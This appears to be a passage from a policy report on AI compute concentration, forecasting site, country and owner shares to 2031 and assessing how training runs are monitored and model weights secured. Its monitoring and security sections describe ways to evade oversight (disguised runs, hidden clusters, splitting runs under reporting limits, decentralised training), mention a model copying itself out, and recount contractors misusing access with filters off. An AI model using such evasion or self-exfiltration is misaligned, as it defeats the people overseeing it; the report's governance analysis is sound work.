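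The projected total for the end of 2028 is less certain than these records suggest. Four Stargate sites, with a combined 13.1 million H100e, have a completion date of December 31, 2028. For some of them, Epoch reached that date by adding a year to an earlier one to allow for delays. If all four open a month late, the 2028 total could fall by up to 29 percent. The projection for Stargate UAE is based on satellite images from November 2025, when only two of its ten planned buildings were partly built.

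### China's missing sites

No Chinese site in the data comes close to a million H100e, but coverage of China is poor. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that only three of the more than 60 large sites Epoch tracked in July 2026 were in China. Estimates for individual Chinese sites can also change a lot. Epoch's June table gave Alibaba's Zhangbei data center about 130,000 H100e. By September the estimate was 32,000 H100e, for a site with 213,000 of Nvidia's weaker H20 chips.

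A hidden Chinese site with a million H100e is possible but unlikely before 2029. Huawei's output for 2026 is about 0.88 million H100e, so the site would need more than a year of production at that rate, or a very large share of China's imported and smuggled chips. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) forecasts that Horinger will stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

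The missing Chinese sites are probably numerous and medium-sized. Adding them would hardly change the table of giant sites, but they are a good reason not to treat the table's 95 percent US share as a forecast of the US share of all AI compute.

### Will the largest site gain share?

The record for the largest site by compute has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while newly sold compute doubles every nine. If both trends held, the largest site would gain on the market by about 30 percent a year:

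2^(12/7) ÷ 2^(12/9) = 3.28 ÷ 2.52 = 1.30

This compares a site's size with chip sales, but its share depends on the whole stock of chips. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, the same rate as the record site, so by this measure the largest site's share hasn't grown. The stock can't keep growing faster than sales for long, so the 30 percent gain could still happen in future.

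The largest site's share of the world's AI compute has hardly changed. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100e in September 2024, which was 2.4 percent of the world's stock of about 4 million, if the stock has grown at Emberson's rate. New Carlisle had 2.3 percent at the end of 2025, and Colossus 2 has about 3 percent now. The last rise is smaller than the error in the data. Three days before the late November list, an Epoch AI page put Colossus 2 at only 1.112 million H100e, which would be 2.2 percent.

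The seven-month figure is also uncertain because it rests on only ten observations, several of them from the same sites. When Epoch randomly varied the sizes and dates within plausible margins of error, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. At the low end, the record would grow more slowly than sales. Pilz and colleagues found that the performance of leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months over a longer period.

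In June 2026 Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. The examples so far have taken a median of 2 to 2.5 years to go from land clearing to one gigawatt, so any rival for early 2027 would already have been a large construction site by mid-2026. Epoch reviewed all the candidates it knew of, and the earliest was Goodnight, due in October 2027. Colossus 2's 1.1 million H100e in mid-2026 was also about a quarter above the trend for the largest site, so a pause in growth would only bring the record back to trend.

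After the pause, the record jumps with Cedar Rapids and Hyperion. If Hyperion opens with 4.25 million H100e in January 2028, the record will have doubled about every nine and a half months since mid-2026, roughly in line with chip sales. After that, the known projects fall far short of the trend, which would require a site of more than 17 million H100e by the end of 2028. The largest planned site, OpenAI's Stargate New Mexico, would have 5.1 million, according to Epoch AI. A site three times as large would need about 6 GW of IT power, and its developer would have to be clearing the land about now.

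Colossus 2 could upset this forecast. TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*, a short item in the Chinese technology press, reports that Elon Musk said on December 6, 2026, that the site's IT power would double in about 30 days, to roughly 2.5 GW. With the same hardware, that would give Colossus 2 about 2.9 million H100e, almost 6 percent of the world total. The site would have to add 1,246 MW in a month, whereas Epoch estimates that it added 456 MW in ten weeks between April and June 2026. SpaceX may be switching on equipment it has already installed, but power capacity can also be ready well before the chips that will use it.

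### What others forecast

The most detailed regional forecast comes from Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future with AI. It predicts that the world's compute will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to about 370 GW by 2031, with annual growth slowing from 2.2-fold to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of the machines that print the finest chip patterns. About 700 of these machines should exist by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI chips between 2026 and 2031, so the forecast is physically possible.

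In the default scenario, the United States has a little under 70 percent of the total in 2031, China 15 percent, Europe 5 percent and other countries 11 percent. Europe's share is based on a database of announced projects and the assumption that developers complete most of them. China's share is an assumption taken from unpublished work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. For the other countries, the forecast cites almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale projects, but 11 percent of the 370 GW total is about 41 GW. The rest would have to come from smaller or unannounced projects.

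These shares understate the US share of compute because Chinese chips do less work per watt. Europe 2031 puts China at 11.5 percent of today's gigawatts but only 5 percent of today's H100e. If that efficiency gap lasted, China's 15 percent of gigawatts in 2031 would equal about 7 percent of H100e, and the US share would rise to about 76 percent. In an alternative scenario, Europe builds much more and reaches 15 percent, with most of the gain coming from the US share, which falls by about 9 points.

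The Federal Reserve's chart of planned clusters shows a very different distribution. It puts the United States at 85 percent of planned capacity for 2027 but only 54 percent for 2030, when the European Union has 3 percent and all other countries have 43 percent. The chart leaves out China, so the true US share would be even lower.

The drop between 2027 and 2030 comes largely from how the chart treats announcements. It counts undated projects in 2030, and two-thirds of the capacity outside the US and EU appears in that year alone. Many of those projects have neither a start date nor a building. The data also end in July 2025, and the 2030 total is equivalent to about 77 million H100s, only 50 percent more than the world probably has today. The 54 percent is still useful as a rough lower bound on how far the US share could fall if the Gulf states and others built everything they had announced.

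A third forecast expects much less total growth. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the International Energy Agency expects demand to grow by about as much as Great Britain uses. That is an average of very roughly 35 GW, about a tenth of the capacity that Europe 2031 expects the world to add. The agency counts 93 large "AI factories" with about 50 GW of projected capacity, or 540 MW each on average. If this forecast is right, a 4 GW site would be a much larger share of the total than under Europe 2031's forecast.

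### Estimates for 2028 and 2031

The formula, with w set to 0.15, gives the 2028 estimates for states, countries and owners. All shares are percentages of the world's AI compute, measured in H100e.

| Level | Today | Sites under construction | Combined | Adjustment | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading US state | 12 | 27 | 14 | +1 | 15 |
| United States | 72 | 95 | 75 | −3 | 72 |
| Top five owners | 71 | 78 | 72 | +1 | 73 |

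The 12 percent for the leading state is a guess, because nobody publishes AI compute by state. Northern Virginia has 11 percent of hyperscale capacity, and Texas has 15 percent of the sites on Epoch's list. Texas gets an extra point because developers can get power sooner there. The US estimate is adjusted down three points because the construction list overrepresents American sites and export licenses now allow large projects in the Gulf. The estimate for the top five owners is adjusted up one point because their share has risen since 2024, though SpaceX and SoftBank partly offset that rise.

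The formula doesn't work for the largest site, since a different site may be the largest each year. Dividing 5.1 million H100e by a world total of 250 million gives about 2 percent.

The ranges below are this report's own estimates. Each has about an 80 percent chance of containing the true value.

| Level | Late 2026 | End of 2028 | End of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest site | 3% | 2% (1 to 4%) | 1.5% (0.5 to 5%) |
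| Leading US state | about 12% | 15% (10 to 22%) | 16% (8 to 28%) |
| United States | 72% | 72% (64 to 79%) | 68% (53 to 79%) |
| Top five owners | 71% (end of 2025) | 73% (64 to 81%) | 69% (53 to 82%) |

The 2031 estimate for the largest site assumes 5 to 6 GW, out of a world total of 370 GW. If power kept doubling every ten months, the rate Epoch AI found, a single site would have about 85 GW at the end of 2031, which is implausible at almost a quarter of the world total. Meta says Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, though Epoch has found no concrete evidence of this at the main site.

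The estimated US share of compute in 2031 is 68 percent, between the Federal Reserve's 54 percent and the 76 percent that Europe 2031's figures imply in H100e. It is closer to the higher figure because most of the foreign projects counted in the lower one are only planned. At 68 percent, compute would be as concentrated as if about two countries shared it equally. Even at the bottom of the range, it would be as concentrated as if fewer than four did.

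The top five owners in 2031 may not be today's five, since SpaceX could replace one of them without changing the combined share much. In this forecast, the top five's share falls gradually after 2028 because developers, governments and newer cloud companies all have reasons to own more of the chips they use, but the range also includes a large increase.

### Five scenarios

The table gives rough central values for the end of 2031 if one assumption changes and the others stay as they are.

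| Scenario | Largest site | Leading US state | United States | Top five owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main forecast | 1.5% | 16% | 68% | 69% |
| Cheap multi-site training | 0.7% | 13% | 67% | 69% |
| Relaxed export controls | 1.5% | 14% | 61% | 65% |
| Taiwan crisis | 2.5% | 12% | 61% | 60% |
| Investment slump | 2.5% | 16% | 70% | 72% |
| More running, less training | 0.8% | 13% | 64% | 67% |

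If training across distant sites became routine, developers could use any site with a few hundred megawatts to spare, similar to the agency's 540 MW average. The largest site might then reach only 2 or 3 GW. Each country's and owner's share of compute would hardly change, because one company would still run the whole network and would have little reason to build it abroad.

**Relaxed export controls.** If, from 2027, a tenth of the chips that would have gone to other countries went to China instead, the US share in 2031 would be 61 percent rather than 68. Chinese cloud companies would own most of the redirected chips, so the top five's share would also fall. This would require Beijing to allow the imports, which it has so far restricted.

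A blockade of Taiwan at the end of 2027 would stop most new supply when the world had about 115 million H100e. If factories elsewhere added 15 million by 2031 and Chinese companies added 25 million, the total would be 155 million. The US share would fall to about 61 percent, even if American sites lost no chips. Huawei's output is normally tiny next to Nvidia's, but it would matter much more with most other supply stopped. The 25 million is a guess, and it depends on China making much more of its own memory.

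An investment slump could raise the largest site's share of the world's AI compute, because companies would finish the projects they had nearly paid for and cancel later ones. If sales stayed at 30 million H100e a year from 2027, the world would have 110 million at the end of 2028, and Hyperion alone would have almost 4 percent. Rich owners would probably gain share too, except Oracle, whose five giant sites all depend on one customer. Epoch calculated in June 2026 that the five hyperscalers' capital spending was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. However, Epoch's case study of Anthropic found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

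Compute could become less concentrated if companies use a larger share of it to run models rather than train them. Serving users doesn't require one enormous site, and governments often want the chips that handle their citizens' data to be within their borders. This shift may have begun, since Epoch AI found that capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than ordinary 8-bit computing capacity. But Epoch AI measured what the hardware can do, and companies can use the same chips for training.

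The United States and the top five owners each keep at least 60 percent in each scenario alone. Relaxed controls combined with a strong shift toward running models would lower the US share to about 57 percent.

### What would change the estimates

Colossus 2 is the first thing to watch in the forecast for the largest site. If satellite images and company filings show 2.5 GW of IT power in use there by spring 2027, the 2028 estimate should rise from 2 to about 3 percent, because SpaceX would have built faster than in any current projection.

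Two Texas projects, Goodnight and the Crusoe expansion at Abilene, are due between September and November 2027 and should have 4 million H100e between them. A better estimate for Texas in 2028 would be 17 percent if both open on time, or 13 percent if both are delayed past the middle of that year.

Customs records are better evidence of the US share than announcements. New chips quickly outnumber old ones, so if less than 65 percent of the chips delivered in a full year went to the United States, the estimate of its 2031 share should fall to around 62 percent. The change would appear in deliveries well before shares of the total stock moved much.

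The owner estimate depends on whether AI developers start buying chips instead of renting them. If OpenAI and Anthropic together bought a tenth of all new chips, the top five's share in 2031 would probably be in the low 60s. The chips might sit in the same buildings, but the cloud companies would own fewer of them.

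## Monitoring training runs at few or many sites

Frontier compute is much easier to find when it is at a few large sites, but concentration helps less in learning what the chips are doing. To monitor a training run, an outsider has to learn where the chips are, whether they are running and what they compute. Outsiders can use satellite images and public records to locate a large site and make a fair estimate of its size. To learn what the chips compute, they need help from the companies involved or instruments at the site, and most of those instruments are still experimental.

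### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Epoch AI learns of possible sites from news, company announcements and earlier research, then looks for them in satellite images. A data center can look like a warehouse from above, but the equipment around it distinguishes it. Cooling units with fans on top stand beside the building or on its roof, backup generators line the walls, and a substation is usually nearby.

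The cooling equipment indicates the site's size, because nearly all the electricity the computers use turns into heat. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of products then gives the capacity of each unit, and

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. One building at Google's data center in Omaha has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, which the model rates at 210.5 MW in total. The water flow listed in a permit works out to about 212 MW.

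Permits also help where images show little. Backup diesel generators pollute the air, so US data centers normally need an air-quality permit, and the application often lists the number of generators and the power of each. Backup power used to be a good guide to a site's peak demand. But the largest AI sites increasingly install too little backup to cover their full load, so a low figure doesn't prove that a site is small.

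The last step converts power into a number of chips. If the company hasn't disclosed its hardware, Epoch assumes that a new building contains the chips its owner was buying about three months earlier. The table shows the calculation for Stargate Abilene, using Epoch's standard factors and assuming Nvidia Blackwell chips that each draw 1,200 watts and provide 2.5 H100e.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
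|---|---|---|
| Power per building | chosen from six estimates of 139 to 190 MW | 147 MW |
| Power of the site | 147 MW × 8 buildings | 1,176 MW |
| IT power | 1,176 MW ÷ 1.4 | 840 MW |
| Number of chips | 840 MW ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) | 402,000 |
| Compute | 402,000 × 2.5 | 1.0 million H100e |

Epoch's published figures are 824 MW and 1.019 million H100e, so the simple version comes within 2 percent. But Abilene is unusually well documented. With the normal margin of error in IT power, about a factor of 1.4, its compute would be anywhere from 0.73 to 1.43 million H100e.

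Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch at first mistook the condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling model doesn't cover them. In tests against other evidence, the model's results were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference value. Epoch had tuned the model partly on the same data, however, so it is probably less accurate at unfamiliar sites.

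### Ajman and Memphis

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with official statements and permits. The images contradicted the company's statements about the site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and aerial photographs of the Memphis site contradicted its permits.

The data center company Khazna announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100 MW site in Ajman. An image from the day before shows disturbed earth inside a new perimeter, so the announcement was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete. But an image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and construction crews still seem to have been working on them in late May. The metal supports didn't look nearly complete until August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel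 structures", according to the study.

The announced opening date was also too optimistic. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then gave December 2026 for the first phase. Anyone adding up announced capacity would have counted 100 MW in the UAE well over a year too early.

In Memphis, permits for the first Colossus site covered 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a chartered plane showed 35 by April 2025. An analyst relying on the permits alone would have missed more than half of them. After residents complained, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and in July it got approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12 turbines.

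The two cases support using images to check documents, but they provide less evidence about how well images measure compute. For Colossus, estimates based on cooling equipment ranged from 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's site database, so this isn't an independent test of Epoch's method.

Images are most useful during construction. Before the roof goes on, they can show how the builders plan to arrange the rows of computers. Once a site is finished, its appearance changes very little, whatever the chips inside are doing.

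### How long a round of inspections takes

Inspectors can check things that satellites can't, such as the number of chips in a hall, but each visit takes time. In 2023, Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, with 70 percent confidence, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026).

Suppose an inspection agency can make 200 visits a year. Visiting each of N sites once would take N/200 years. The agency makes about 55 visits during a 100-day training run, so if it visits sites in random order, the chance that it visits a particular site during the run is 55/N.

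| Sites to inspect | Number | Years per round | Chance of a visit during a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch's list, December 2026 | 99 | 0.5 | 55% |
| Above 10 MW, 2023 | 335 to 1,325 | 1.7 to 6.6 | 16% to 4% |
| Above 0.1 MW, 2023 | 10,000 to 30,000 | 50 to 150 | 0.5% to 0.2% |

An inspection round that takes roughly 2 to 7 years is slow but could still deter some violations. A round that takes 50 to 150 years is useless, because AI chips last only a few years. The agency would do far better to concentrate on the biggest sites. The 99 sites on Epoch's list have an estimated 46 percent of the world's AI compute, and inspectors could visit each of them twice a year.

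The 2023 counts are out of date. They were probably too low even in 2023 because they missed many company-run and Chinese data centers, though they also include data centers with few or no AI chips. No newer count uses the same 10 MW cutoff, but several suggest that the number has grown. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Operators to Account for 67% of all Data Center Capacity* counts 1,360 data centers run by hyperscale companies alone at the end of 2025, which would take almost seven years to inspect. *The Hidden Water Geography of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a list of 472 hyperscale data centers in the United States with power estimates.

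In July 2026 Synergy Research Group knew of almost 1,500 more large data centers in the worldwide pipeline. The Uptime Institute's *Giant data centers 1H26* (2026) counted 84 new proposals for sites above 100 MW in the first half of the year. Even if developers build only some of these, an agency with a fixed staff will fall further behind every year unless it ignores most sites.

### Sites too small to find

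Inspectors can visit only sites that someone has found. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW, which hold roughly 10,000 H100e, and that detection gets much harder below that size. Cooling towers stand out beside a small building, but a 1 MW site can instead use the same kind of air-cooled chiller as a hospital or supermarket.

The evidence for the 10 MW detection threshold is thin. It comes mainly from one open-source classifier, which found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could escape detection if their owners hid them. But intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than public researchers can.

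A single site near the 10 MW line is too small for a frontier run. With 10,000 H100e working at a third of peak speed, repeating Grok 4's training would take about 2.4 years, though repeating GPT-4's would take only five weeks. Satellites are therefore useful for finding frontier training but poorly suited to enforcing a limit set at the level of older models, and better algorithms will keep increasing what a small site can do.

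Tracking chips from the factory avoids some of this problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer it to searching for secret data centers, partly because many data centers can act as one and partly because so few companies make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 78 percent of AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. The buildings on Epoch's list now hold only 46 percent of compute.

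Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, leaving perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. Smuggled chips would be among the hardest to trace. A million chips is a weak upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster, since Abilene has about that many H100e. But a single site that large would be very hard to hide, so the missing chips are more likely to be spread across many smaller sites.

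### Whether the chips are running

Electricity use is the simplest sign that chips are working. If a site runs on grid power, the utility can see this use immediately, and one large site has only one set of meters to read. Outsiders have to rely on heat. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to tell when a data center has started operating. The Federation of American Scientists suggests trying thermal satellites too, and notes that one launched in March 2026 can distinguish features about 3.5 meters across.

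High power use doesn't show that a site is training a model, because serving users can take just as much electricity. At best, total consumption can rule out a training run of a given size, if the site has used too little energy for one.

### What the chips compute

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, start from declarations, in which companies report what chips they have and what they use them for. A verifier then has to check that the declared work really happened, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden clusters. A violator would choose whichever check was easiest to beat, so

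chance of detection ≈ the lowest chance among the four checks

If inspectors would catch 95 percent of false declarations but only 30 percent of hidden clusters, a careful violator would hide a cluster and face about a 30 percent chance of being caught.

Baker and colleagues propose strengthening each check with six largely independent sources of evidence: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If three independent sources each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would expose it would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5 percent. In practice the sources may fail together, since a government able to silence employees may also be able to interfere with sensors.

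| Method | What it can show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Declarations | chips owned and work done, if true | usable now, needs a legal duty |
| On-site inspections | number of chips, signs of tampering | usable now, needs access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | hidden sites, false reports | usable now, effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | hidden sites and undeclared work | in use, hard for others to check |
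| Chip records | who received each chip | partial records now, full tracking not built |
| Power sensors | signs of training | meters exist, analysis experimental |
| Network taps | data passing between chips | needs development |
| On-chip records | work done by each chip | needs more secure chips |

Methods that rely on people are the closest to ready. In a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), foreign inspectors would use interviews mainly as spot checks and would value whistleblowers most for information unavailable any other way. These methods work better at large sites because more people work there. A secret project with a small, loyal staff could avoid exposure for a long time.

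Technical methods could show much more. Many AI chips already have versions of secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, and of Confidential Computing, which can run an agreed test on secret data without exposing it. A verifier could use these features to make chips keep reliable records of their work. But Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and the verifier also has to trust the chip's manufacturer. Network taps and power sensors are attractive while older chips are still in use, because they could be added to existing data centers.

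A facility's power draw can reveal training because the chips use a lot of power while computing and less while exchanging results. In a large run, this cycle repeats about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. The method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Disguising a run was possible but generally expensive.

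All of those results come from simulated data centers. The method detects a rhythm, not training itself, so other work with a similar cycle can cause a false alarm. At one false alarm per hundred five-minute readings, a single site would produce about three a day, so a verifier would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone.

Measurements closer to the chip use real hardware but cover less of it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. Kimpson and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, instead used readings from the chip's own counters and tested them on 93 training workloads, 59 of them disguised. They reported about 98 percent accuracy overall but much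 lower accuracy on the hardest disguised cases. The method also depends on hardware that the operator controls.

Concentration makes sites easier to find and visit, but even a very accurate monitoring system could miss a lot of computing at a large one. If records for Colossus 2 left 1 percent of its capacity unexplained for 90 days, the missing work could be 7.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at a third of peak speed, almost four times GPT-4's training run. At a site with 10,000 H100e, the same 1 percent would be less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

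The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart as their patterns of computation converge, and that models can gain abilities from extra computing at inference time. Reinforcement learning already mixes them, so a properly working sensor at a site that only generates practice attempts could still fail to detect that the site is contributing to a training run.

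### One run at many sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) examines how multi-site and internet-wide training affect oversight. Both weaken the assumption that a frontier run takes place in one conspicuous building. They also make a run harder to measure, because no single site has a record of the total FLOP.

The difference between a company's multi-site run and an internet-wide project matters most when a government wants to stop the training. A company can stop its own run, so a government with authority over the company can order it to. Some internet-wide projects aim for a network with no central operator, in which the remaining machines reorganize and continue when others drop out. Kryś and colleagues found no training system that was fully decentralized in this way, but several start-ups were working toward one. If one succeeded, authorities would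 have no obvious person or building to approach.

A developer could also divide a training run to stay under reporting limits. To address this, Kryś and colleagues suggest identity checks on cloud customers, workload monitoring, on-chip mechanisms and information sharing between cloud providers.

Heim and Pilz think the danger decentralized training poses to oversight is overstated, at least for frontier models. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough compute for a frontier training run, however many sites they use. Governments can track those companies' chip purchases, and cloud providers know which customers rent large amounts of compute. The separate sites would still be too big to keep secret, as would the construction of the fiber connecting them.

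The argument about site size is convincing. In the design for a 10 GW run described earlier, each of the 23 sites has at least 300 MW to draw on, thirty times the size at which satellite detection becomes reliable. The argument about fiber is weaker, because a lot of unused fiber is already in the ground and newer training methods need less bandwidth.

Splitting a run can even make it easier for inspectors to come across. Take the agency with 200 visits a year and 1,325 sites to inspect. It has a 4 percent chance of visiting the site of a 100-day run that uses only one. If the run uses 23 of the sites, the chance of visiting at least one is

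1 − (1 − 0.041)²³ ≈ 62%

This helps only if the inspectors recognize that what they find is part of a larger run. They would need the operator's network records or declarations to connect the sites, and records from all 23 sites to add up the FLOP. When one company runs all the sites, inspectors can ask it for all the records.

This may not stay true, mainly because developers could spread reinforcement learning over smaller sites without large fiber links. Ege Erdil, a researcher quoted in Transformer, stresses that the effects of reinforcement learning are highly uncertain. Kryś and colleagues expect the largest companies to keep their lead, because low-communication methods let a developer spread out its chips but don't reduce how many it needs.

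### Sites, countries and owners

Dispersal harms monitoring most when it spreads compute among many owners. A company with 23 data centers has one set of purchase records and one management team that a regulator can question. If 23 companies owned the same buildings, the regulator would need 23 declarations, and a false one would be easier to miss. Smaller owners also attract less attention from journalists, employ fewer potential whistleblowers, and may buy chips through resellers. Training over the internet is the extreme case, because the contributors may not even know each other.

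Spreading one owner's chips over more sites weakens oversight less if each site stays well above 10 MW. Inspections cost more, but satellite images still show the buildings and the owner still has the records. Below that size, oversight weakens quickly, mainly because outsiders can no longer check whether the owner has declared everything. Moving sites between regions of one country hardly affects oversight, except that some local governments publish fewer permits.

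The spread of compute to more countries is a serious problem for monitoring when the new hosts refuse to cooperate. Satellites can observe sites without a host's permission, but inspections, utility records and surveillance flights generally require it. A treaty could reverse some of the dispersal by requiring owners to move their chips into monitored facilities. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only the superintelligence agreement includes this requirement.

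For several years, ownership of the compute used for frontier training is likely to remain concentrated enough to monitor. Even at the low end of the forecast for 2031, five companies would own about half of the world's AI compute. A regulator that required those five to report their large customers and training runs would learn more from the reports than from satellite images of every site they own, if it had some way to check them.

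## Securing model weights and data centers

Keeping a training run at a few sites makes the model's weights harder to steal, but it also lets one drone strike or blackout stop more of the work. Two or three sites in different regions give most of the available protection against these disruptions, while the risk of theft rises with every site that holds the weights.

### What thieves and attackers want

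A thief can use stolen model weights almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. A model with a trillion weights can fit on a one-terabyte drive.

Training methods are harder to contain than weights. According to a later RAND report, developers can keep weights in one central place, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. An engineer can remember a model's design but not a trillion numbers, so reducing the number of sites protects the weights much more than the methods.

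The chips need protection mainly from damage. Stealing enough of them to train a frontier model would take a fleet of trucks, but a fire or a missile can destroy them on site. Users and the developer's researchers also need the sites to keep running.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, including wiretaps, bribery, armed break-ins, military takeover and finding a less protected copy. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds the risk that a model could copy itself out.

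### RAND's five levels

RAND ranks security on five levels, SL1 to SL5, according to the attackers a system can probably stop.

| Level | Attackers | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs | passwords plus a second check, access logs |
| SL2 | professionals making a moderate effort | encrypted links, weights on a few monitored systems |
| SL3 | crime syndicates and insiders | very limited access, sweeps for hidden devices |
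| SL4 | leading state-backed groups in standard operations | hardware limits on data leaving, encryption during use |
| SL5 | the most capable states in top-priority operations | completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to set out what a data center would need to reach that level. The upper security levels are based on informed opinion and have not been tested. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

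Google and Anthropic both use this scale in their 2026 safety policies, but neither gives the level the company has reached. Google recommends "2+", which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded groups outside government, for models that could greatly help with biological or cyber attacks. It recommends SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. It may accept a lower level if comparable models from other companies have weaker security.

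Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) promises to maintain the protections of ASL-3, a level on the company's own scale. The policy recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate research or replace leading weapons specialists, but Anthropic won't commit to reaching that level on its own. Under its earlier, stricter policy, the company had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic is also funding "moonshot" research into stopping the best-resourced attackers.

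These policies suggest that protections today are around SL2 or SL3, so a capable intelligence service could probably steal a frontier model's weights if it made this a priority.

### Five sites or twenty-three

Suppose a developer keeps a full copy of the weights at each of n sites, and each site has a 1 percent chance of a successful theft in a year. If the thefts are independent,

chance of at least one theft = 1 − (1 − 0.01)ⁿ

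This gives 4.9 percent for five sites and 20.6 percent for 23, the number in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. The 1 percent figure is invented, and changing the other assumptions changes the results a lot.

| Assumption | 5 sites | 23 sites |
|---|---|---|
| All risk independent | 4.9% | 20.6% |
| Half the risk shared by all sites | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| All risk shared | 1% | 1% |
| Independent risk, fixed budget divided among sites | 4.9% | 66% |

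Sites share risk when they run the same software or when one administrator has access to all of them. A thief who exploits such a weakness has to succeed only once, however many sites there are. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant danger, so shared risk could well be more than half of the total risk.

The 66 percent comes from assuming that halving the spending at a site doubles its risk, which raises the yearly risk at each of the 23 sites to 4.6 percent. The assumption is too pessimistic, because one security team and one set of software can protect every site, so only guards, fences and inspections cost 23 times as much.

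Attackers may also try harder at a bigger site. The five sites would lose their advantage if this raised the yearly risk at each to about 4.5 percent. But a small training site can be just as attractive to someone who wants the weights. Each block of several thousand chips holds the complete model, so a thief can choose whichever of the 23 sites has the worst security. A large site is more attractive mainly when the attacker wants to destroy chips or when several developers keep models there.

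### Links, contractors and host governments

Multi-site training sends valuable data out of the building. In ordinary data parallelism, the sites exchange gradients, and a spy with an early copy of the training run and a record of every exchange could in principle work out the current weights. Decoupled DiLoCo and reinforcement learning at distant sites send the weights themselves. Developers therefore have to encrypt the links, which RAND already expects at SL2. Encryption works well against wiretaps, so the equipment at each end and the people who hold the keys are probably the weaker points.

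The speed of the links is a harder problem. At SL4, RAND wants hardware that limits how fast data can leave the system holding the weights. A one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits, so

time to copy the model out = 8 × 10¹² bits ÷ output limit

At 1 megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy a model's weights, and the developer might notice. Microsoft's 400-terabit-per-second network between its Wisconsin and Atlanta sites could carry the same weights in a fiftieth of a second. A developer can't slow the links between sites that train together, so it has to limit what leaves the whole group. A thief who gets into the least secure site is already past that barrier.

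Every site also needs its own guards, electricians and cooling contractors, and RAND wants developers at SL3 to check the whole supply chain, including the air conditioners. An incident at Anthropic shows how contractors can get more access than a company intends, although it didn't involve a training site. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few workers at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used several models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The flaw remained open for several weeks, but nobody took any weights.

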